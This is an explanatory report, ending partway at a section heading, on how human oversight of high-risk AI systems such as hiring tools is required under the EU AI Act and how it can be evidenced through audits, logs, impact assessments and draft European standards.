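# Verifiable human oversight of AI: what governance frameworks require and how it can be demonstrated

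## Human oversight, and what it means to verify it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can disregard, change or stop what it does. Lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard where software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for a class of systems. Oversight is verifiable when an outsider, such as an inspector, an auditor or a court, can check from evidence that it exists and works. No single rule sets out a complete duty of verifiable oversight, so organisations have to assemble it from separate rules on design, staffing, record-keeping and accountability.

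A hiring case from *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), illustrates the difficulty. The case is part of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report that drew on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers. An employer uses a tool that scores each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the score and the applicant's answers, and was trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

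Every rejection in this case needs a click from the manager, so the employer can say that a human decided. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO made that argument about their own tools. In the ICO's view, the manager "rubber-stamped" the red rejections and the tool, in effect, made them.

The click proves only that somebody was there. To decide who is right, an inspector would want to know what was on the manager's screen, how long the manager looked at it, whether the manager had ever moved an applicant marked red forward, and whether applicants would have fared any worse with no manager. An employer could have excellent evidence on one of these questions and none on the rest.

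### Who does what

Article 3 of the AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The manager is the reviewer, the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system or check its outputs. In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, while data protection authorities often use the word for the individual at the screen.

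A high-risk system is one that the Act subjects to its fullest set of requirements, because of either its use or the product it is part of. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Euronews (2025) gives as examples systems that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications, so an employer in the EU using the same hiring tool would be deploying a high-risk system. The requirements do not apply yet. According to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

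An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output, such as inviting an applicant the system marked red to an interview. The Act's current text on oversight, carried on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems so that people can "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists treat it mainly as a problem of misplaced attention, with causes that include tiredness, workload, task complexity and screen layout. Expertise does not reliably protect against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in which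 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

This makes agreement between reviewer and machine hard to interpret. If the hiring manager rejects 200 red applicants in a row, the manager may never have looked at them, the manager may have read every application and deferred to the score anyway, or the tool may have been right all 200 times.

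### Before, during or after

In the hiring case, the manager approves each output before any rejection is sent. This works for decisions that arrive one at a time and can wait. Other systems act too fast or too continuously for that, so a person monitors them while they run and steps in when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does in an automated car. People can also review a sample of past decisions, then correct individual cases or the system itself.

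The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But some faults show only across many cases. A manager who looks at one application at a time will not notice that the tool marks down one group of applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Having more overseers can also blur responsibility. The paper tested its documentation template on a hiring system and found this risk between the two people formally in charge.

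The arrangements also leave very different evidence. Approving each output produces at least a click per case, and reviewing outputs afterwards usually produces a report. Monitoring may leave no evidence of oversight, because the logs of an uneventful shift can be identical whether or not the overseer was paying attention.

Policy documents often use three other labels from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. The European Commission lists them as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin, whose summary adds that this is often impossible and not always desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that a person is involved in designing the system and monitoring its operation. Human-in-command is broader and includes choosing whether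 to use the system at all. All three labels describe what a person is able to do, and evidence of that ability is only weak evidence of oversight, because even the manager who rejects red applicants with a glance is in the loop.

### What evidence can show

An organisation can try to prove three things about its human oversight: that it has a procedure suited to the task, that people carried it out, and that decisions were better as a result.

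Financial auditors have long distinguished between how a control is designed and how it operates. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, makes this distinction in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal controls. These are the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. A control has design effectiveness if it can prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it is working as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

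The PCAOB also ranks the auditor's methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff is the weakest, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, so an employer's statement that "a human decided" is the weakest kind of evidence. Training slides are stronger, but they show how the oversight was designed. A log of which answers the manager opened helps show how it operates, as does having a second reader decide a sample of red applications afresh.

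The hiring manager in the ICO's example shows how a procedure can exist without anyone carrying it out. The employer had a dashboard, access to the applicants' answers and training that told managers to review every score. A manager who followed this procedure could have caught an applicant whom the tool had scored wrongly, but this manager did not follow it.

The design was arguably poor too. The auditors' design test assumes that people follow the procedure, and the test's wording doesn't cover whether they have time to, which matters for human review of AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that review can preserve oversight in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A procedure that gives one manager an afternoon to review a thousand applications is flawed by design. Reviewers can also lack authority. When England's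 exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. Such a group cannot correct a result, however diligently it works.

Suppose the employer fixes all this, and the manager reads every red application in full. Suppose also that the tool has marked 200 applicants red and was wrong about 20 of them. A manager with a strong automation bias might read all 200 files and agree with the tool every time. The employer could then prove that the manager reviewed every case, but those 20 people would still be wrongly rejected.

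A more independent manager could make more wrong decisions. If a manager overrides the tool 30 times, reinstating 5 of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants but sending 25 unsuitable ones to interview, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 40. Yet the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, would now be 15 per cent, which looks healthy.

Proof that people carried out a review does not show that it helped, which is what several of the bodies writing about oversight care about most. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, the person detects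 the system's errors and overrides them. At the highest, the person and system together outperform either alone. A data protection regulator may instead ask whether the person had real influence over the decision, which a reviewer can have and still use badly.

Accountants have less need for a separate test of outcomes because the design test already covers whether a control can catch errors, and much of bookkeeping has an invoice or bank statement to check the entry against. Hiring has no such document. Laux and Ruschemeier regard the lack of a right answer as one of the main obstacles to proving automation bias in law. In their example, a provider states that its selection tool is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The tool then invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the result is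 unfair by the provider's standard. A reviewer may still judge the result fair and let it stand (with groups this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap), and the reviewer would have to follow EU non-discrimination law, not the provider's threshold. Whether the reviewer missed an error depends on whose standard applies, which cannot be determined from a log.

Practical guidance already lists the different kinds of evidence separately. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes items on having a documented governance framework, recording and analysing every override, auditing a sample of decision logs (10 per cent, for example), and measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions. An institution could meet the documentation item and none of the others. Even meeting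 every item would not settle whether the institution complies with the law, because the EDPS does not offer the checklist as a formal test of compliance.

### A complete record can show that nobody judged

People who build record-keeping systems tend to talk about reconstructing decisions, which is narrower than verifying oversight. Reconstructing a decision means using records to establish what the system produced, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer did.

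Many organisations probably fall short even of this. Thokozile Phiri, in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later the hospital can show that an override happened, but it may not be able to show which version of the model was running, what confidence score appeared, or whether the clinician could still have intervened at that moment. Royce Priem replied in the same thread that some of these facts exist only while the decision is being made, so they are lost unless the system records them then. Both were giving personal opinions without figures, but the technical point is sound.

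Suppose the hiring tool does capture everything. Its log shows that a red score appeared at 14:02:10, that nobody opened the applicant's answers, and that the manager clicked "reject" at 14:02:12. An inspector can reconstruct the decision completely from this record and see that no one exercised any judgement. A manager can also oversee the tool without being able to prove it, for example by carefully reading every application on paper but keeping no notes.

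Records are also better at disproving oversight than at proving it. If a manager spent two seconds on a review and never opened the answers, that is strong evidence that no review took place, but four minutes with the answers open is only weak evidence that one did, because the manager may have been on the phone. The PCAOB similarly says of controls in general that it usually takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

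A single case will not usually reveal automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists need many data points to establish a bias, and they expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of the work, including time stamps that suggest lapses of attention. Verification therefore requires patterns across many decisions, and ideally some cases where the person verifying the oversight knew the right answer beforehand. The EDPS checklist includes such exercises, in which the organisation plants artificial anomalies and measures how quickly and accurately the reviewer responds.

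### Three meanings of "harmonised"

In discussions of oversight rules, "harmonised" has different senses that are easy to confuse. The AI Act's rules are harmonised in that one text applies across all EU member states, so a provider in Portugal has the same duties as a provider in Finland. The recitals, as reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of the Act, refer to "uniform obligations for operators" and base them on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which authorises single-market legislation.

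A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It turns general duties into specifications that an engineer can work to. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means they are legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

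In the loosest sense, people also call rules harmonised when countries merely drift towards similar ones. Rules with similar wording can still differ greatly in legal force. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* observes that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Two governments may both call for human oversight of hiring tools when only one can penalise an employer who ignores it. A presumption of conformity also applies only under EU law, so it would not decide how the ICO regards a British manager who clicks "reject" after a glance.

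## What the EU AI Act asks of those who build and use high-risk systems

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider must design a system that people can oversee and write instructions for overseeing it. The deployer must follow those instructions and appoint suitable people to oversee the system. The Act gives the individual reviewer no duties. So if an inspector suspects that the hiring manager in the ICO's example only glances at red applications, the inspector would have to ask what the software company built and what the employer arranged.

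### Adding a reviewer does not change the classification

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employer cannot avoid these duties by arguing that the manager makes the final decision and the tool only advises. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. According to the draft, "the only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". The draft treats oversight as a legal requirement for systems already classified as high-risk.

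Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. Human involvement can help a little, as evidence that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment, or improves work that a person has already completed. But a provider cannot qualify a system for the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, advises reading all four conditions narrowly. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a tool into modules that look harmless individually, because the draft treats the combined configuration as a single system. The hiring tool would probably not qualify anyway, since scoring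 applicants on their answers looks like profiling.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and planned to revise them after feedback. A reversal on human involvement would be surprising, because the passage follows closely from the wording of Article 6, which classifies systems by what they are for.

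### What the provider must build

Article 14 sets out the provider's oversight duties. Its first paragraph, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with appropriate "human-machine interface tools". The Act does not define "effectively", and the paragraph does not by itself require a person to approve every output. A system can be in use for years, and a provider could plausibly meet the requirement with live monitoring or, for some systems, regular checks of recent decisions.

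Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use, and the Act's definition of such misuse includes the results of predictable human behaviour. Busy managers can be expected to skim applications, so a provider has arguably not done enough if its tool is safe only when every manager reads every application.

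Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hiring tool, the provider could hide the score until the manager has opened the applicant's answers, and could identify a daily limit on applications per manager as a measure for the employer to carry out. An inspector can check that the score is hidden by using the software, but has to go to each employer to check the daily limit.

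Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each ability with examples of what an inspector could check. The Act does not specify these checks.

| The reviewer must be able to | An inspector could check | The text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Whether the provider discloses known limits and whether faults show up on screen | How much understanding is enough |
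| Remain aware of automation bias | Whether training and on-screen warnings cover it | Whether awareness changes anyone's decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether explanations or other interpretation tools exist, and whether test users understand them | How many misreadings are acceptable |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the controls exist and work | Whether reviewers use them when they should |
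| Intervene or stop the system | Whether a stop brings it to a safe state | When a reviewer ought to stop it |

The item on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only that reviewers can "remain aware" of the bias, and a provider could argue that a warning banner is enough. A manager who knows about the bias can still defer to the system when tired and faced with 300 applications. Screen layout and workload are both known causes. The provider controls the layout, but workload is largely up to the employer, whom Article 14 does not address directly.

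### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

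An inspector can check whether two people confirmed the match before the deployer acted, and the Act's logging rules require these systems to record who verified each result. It is harder to check whether the two people confirmed it separately. If both see the system's suggested match before they compare the images, both may defer to it, and the log will still contain two names and two times.

The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot decide for itself to do without the second person. But public authorities have strong reasons to use the technology in these fields, so a few national laws could exempt a large share of its actual use.

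Some rules still protect people whom the police identify from recorded footage, though none of them requires a second person to check the match. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, bans police decisions that adversely affect someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of the identification system. Police must also document each use in the relevant file. For a targeted search, they need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts.

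### The instructions connect the provider to the reviewer

Reviewers usually don't meet the people who built the system, but Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs.

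An inspector can check a set of instructions against this list item by item, but instructions that meet every item may still not help a reviewer. Suppose the hiring tool's instructions report that it scores 94 per cent of applicants correctly. That figure satisfies an item on the list, but the manager needs to know how often a red score is wrong. Even if 94 per cent of all scores are correct, a large share of the red ones could be mistakes.

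Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions require managers to open an applicant's answers before any rejection, an employer that knowingly lets managers skip this step is in breach. If they require only that a human make the final decision, the same employer may well comply with Article 26(1). The provider therefore writes much of the standard that its customers must meet. Strict instructions protect the provider when something goes wrong, but they also make the product harder to sell to employers who want to save time, and the Act does not settle which incentive will be stronger.

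Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An inspector can check training from records, and can test authority by asking whether the hiring manager may invite an applicant rated red to interview without a superior's approval. Competence is more a matter of judgement, because the Act names no qualification and the right one depends on the system. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms, but a sensible reading has to include time for oversight, which the article does not mention.

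Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on high-risk systems. For this to work, what reviewers notice has to reach someone with the power to suspend the system. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they decide whether to set up a channel for this.

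Many deployers seem to have given little thought to proving any of this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), finds that teams asked about Article 26(2) "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can read a confidence score or would get into trouble for overriding one.

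This is partly because the Act requires more proof from providers than from deployers. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation demonstrating that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), keeps that duty but lets small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, use a simplified form. Article 26 places no equivalent general duty on deployers. They must keep the system's automatic logs and cooperate with the authorities, but the article does not require an employer to record why it considered a particular manager competent.

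### Some deployers must describe their oversight in advance

Article 27 partly fills this gap by requiring certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council using the hiring tool would have to carry out an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

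The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. It must also describe how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the instructions for use. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and updates the information when circumstances change. The authority could later compare logs and interviews with this written account of the intended oversight. Auditors would class the account as evidence of design, because the deployer writes it before anyone has reviewed a case.

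How useful these accounts are will depend a good deal on the template deployers fill in. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a consultation that runs until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office drafted the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27, and an explanatory notice covers topics including who must do an assessment and when. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template. A standard template makes assessments easy to compare, but if deployers can answer its question on oversight with a sentence such as "a trained manager reviews all outputs", the authority will probably receive the same answer from many of them.

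The *Digital Omnibus* also lets deployers refer to, or copy from, any impact assessment they have already done under data protection law. This saves work, but a deployer could reuse a description of oversight written for a different legal test.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities could scrutinise a system more rigorously before its use. It also argues that the obligations on providers are fully harmonised. If this is right, the evidence a council must produce about its reviewers could differ between Portugal and Finland, even though the rules for building the system are the same.

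### People can ask for an explanation afterwards

Evidence of oversight can also help deployers explain their decisions to the people affected, who have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an Annex III system's output, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

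Article 26(11) supports this right by requiring deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system, since applicants who do not know about the tool are unlikely to ask about it.

To answer honestly, an employer has to know what the manager did. If the manager rejected an applicant rated red after two seconds, the truthful explanation is that the score decided the outcome. An employer that writes "our hiring manager carefully considered your application" has made a claim that the logs may show to be false. Article 86 could therefore reveal individual cases where oversight was only nominal, if people use it and somebody checks the answers. But it does not entitle the applicant to a fresh review, and an employer that admits relying on the score has still given an explanation.

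### Does the Act require good oversight?

The Act mostly requires the conditions for good oversight. Article 14 concerns what the system enables people to do, and Article 26(2) concerns whom the deployer assigns to oversee it. Neither explicitly requires the reviewer to catch errors or decisions to be better than they would have been without a reviewer. Suppose a provider supplies a well-designed tool with clear instructions, and the employer follows them and appoints a competent, well-supported manager. If the manager reads every application and still agrees with all 20 of the tool's mistakes, it is hard to say which of these articles anyone has broken.

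Article 14 sets a design requirement, but it can arguably be read to cover whether oversight works in practice. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and paragraph 2 makes the reduction of risk the purpose of oversight. If testing shows that ordinary managers almost never notice the tool's errors, an authority could conclude that people cannot effectively oversee it, whatever controls it has. This seems the best reading, because otherwise "effectively" would add nothing. An authority could use it against a provider whose system's errors most reviewers miss, but it would not help much against one inattentive manager using a system that other people oversee well.

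A legislator also has reasons to require only the conditions for oversight, rather than good results. A provider cannot control what happens in a customer's office. An employer can control workload and training but cannot guarantee that a person will notice a particular error, and in hiring people often disagree about what counts as an error. A strict duty to achieve good results might also push employers towards whatever is easiest to measure, such as a target override rate. However, when the law requires only conditions, an organisation can meet many of the requirements with documents and working controls while its reviewers contribute very little.

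More detailed rules, in harmonised standards or Commission guidelines, could narrow the gap. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that further guidelines would supplement those on classification. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight article. The *Digital Omnibus* added the deployer duties in Article 26 to that list. The Omnibus set no deadline for these guidelines, but set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law.

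### When the duties start

The *Digital Omnibus* left the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 and the core of Article 27 unchanged, but postponed most of these duties. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it. According to the Official Journal text from the European Parliament and Council, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, when the two institutions signed it. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

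| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Explaining decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Oversight by design, instructions, staffing and impact assessments for Annex III uses (Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight by design, instructions and staffing for AI in regulated products (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |
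| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the softer literacy rule, providers and deployers are to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26(2) will still require reviewers to have the necessary competence, but until December 2027 the literacy rule is the Act's main rule on what the hiring manager should know.

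It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an applicant rejected today could argue that the right already applies. The employer could answer that the rules classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet, so no system meets the description in Article 86. The employer probably has the better argument, especially given how the amended Act treats older systems.

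Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. An employer could buy an unchanged 2026 hiring tool in 2029 and still have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent reviewer. Providers that frequently update their software may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

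Lawmakers defended the delay mainly on practical grounds. The standards meant to give providers technical solutions were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity. Lawmakers argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably, and that the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

This argument for delay is fairly persuasive for Articles 13 and 14, since a company that designs oversight tools without a standard may have to rebuild them a year later. It is weaker for Article 26(2), because an employer doesn't need an engineering standard to let a manager overrule a score or to allow enough time for reading. Some delay for deployers is still defensible, because they depend on instructions that providers have not yet had to write, and nobody would enforce the duty without a functioning authority. The claim that protection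 is undiminished is harder to accept, because moving the start date also moved the cut-off for older systems. Providers of Annex III systems therefore have 16 more months to market designs that may never have to meet Article 14.

The amendment changes the requirements for AI in regulated products as well as the timetable. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where existing product law gives equivalent protection. Those rules may limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply, including Article 14 on human oversight. Machinery moves almost entirely outside the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, including the design rules in Article 14. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so companies that use the machinery may have no duty to appoint a competent reviewer with authority and support.

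## How European standards turn the oversight duty into testable requirements

The AI Act says people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but an engineer cannot test a product against that word. Harmonised standards should translate it into specifications. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and providers need it before December 2027, when the duty starts to apply to stand-alone systems.

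### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards on particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, it sent a request in 2023 to two private bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. It sent them an amended request in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas for standards, including risk management, logging, human oversight and quality management.

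CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but do not draft or vote. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Normally the committee then deals with the comments and the national bodies vote on the result.

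The European Commission assesses the finished standard. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources.

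These criteria are easier to apply to a stop button than to a hiring manager's oversight, because two laboratories can test the same button and get the same result, while two groups of managers may differ widely in how often they notice a wrong red score. The criterion on resources also makes it hard for a standard to limit how many applications a manager reviews in a day. That criterion can't be absolute, though, because Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a requirement for a company.

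In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts then in progress. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

If the final assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

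### What following a standard gives a provider

Citing a standard in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, public authorities that think a system breaks the law then have the burden of disproving conformity.

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool follows every clause of a cited oversight standard, and an authority then finds that managers at ten employers miss nearly all of the tool's errors. The authority could use this finding to rebut the presumption, but it would have to explain why a product that passed the agreed tests is unlawful.

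The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the Act, and a provider that follows only the clauses on human oversight is not presumed to meet the requirements on data quality. The European Commission's 2025 request ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system. The presumption therefore does not extend to Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent reviewers. So an employer that uses hiring software cannot cite the software company's compliance as proof that its own managers have time to read applications.

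Following a standard is voluntary. A provider can meet Article 14 with its own design and tests, but then has to justify them to the authorities without the presumption of conformity. Most providers will probably prefer the standard, so its writers will have a good deal of influence over what oversight means in practice.

### What the draft on human oversight covers

The draft is called prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a proposed standard. Oversight initially shared a draft with other topics. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued a guideline to help companies until the standards are available, which referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026 the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), was listing a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only oversight.

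The British standards body BSI, in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are mostly providers. The German standards institute DIN publishes the draft's table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full text for about 105 euros. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what a provider must do about them.

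The main chapter starts with objectives and then turns to risk management. Its headings include the identification of risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, and "overload and conflict". This order is sensible because a provider has to know what could go wrong, and how quickly, before deciding whether a person could prevent it.

### When a person is too slow to be the safeguard

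An example with invented figures shows why reaction time matters. An AI system controls the pressure in a gas network and raises an alert when it detects a fault. Harm follows 30 seconds after the alert unless somebody intervenes. The reviewer needs 10 seconds to notice the alert and another 35 to understand it and act, so the intervention comes 15 seconds too late.

10 + 35 = 45 seconds, against the 30 available

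The reviewer acts 15 seconds too late. A louder alarm would not be enough, because even a reviewer who noticed the alert instantly would need 35 seconds. Human approval therefore cannot be the safeguard here, and requiring it before a shutdown would be dangerous because it would delay the shutdown until too late.

The provider has to change the design. It could make the system enter a safe state automatically when the alert sounds, and leave the reviewer to decide whether to restart it. Or it could make the system detect the fault earlier. An alert 60 seconds before the harm would give the reviewer 15 seconds to spare.

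That margin disappears if the reviewer is responsible for two networks. Suppose both raise an alert at once. The reviewer notices both after 10 seconds but has to handle them in turn, finishing the first after 45 seconds and the second after 80, which is 20 seconds too late. A provider that tested the system with one alert at a time would miss this failure.

An inspector can check this arithmetic, but also needs to know where the 45-second figure came from. An average measured with rested engineers in a quiet room is weak evidence of how slow the slowest responses will be on a night shift, and it is the slowest responses that lead to harm.

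### Three kinds of measure

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the gas network, retrospective review comes too late to prevent the harm, although it could reveal that alerts keep arriving late. Alert-triggered intervention fails with 30 seconds' notice but can work with 60. Continuous monitoring might let a person notice the pressure drifting before an alert sounds, if they are still paying attention after four uneventful hours.

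Hiring decisions can usually wait, so the choice depends more on whether the employer can undo a mistake. Retrospective review could work well while the job is still open, but it does little for a wrongly rejected applicant once somebody else has started work. The ICO's hiring manager approves each output before it takes effect. None of the draft's three headings obviously describes this, though the draft may well treat it under one of them.

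Another group of clauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. One is headed "Limitations on residual risk". A strict limit could stop providers from relying mainly on safety instructions that busy managers may not follow.

### Controls are easier to test than people

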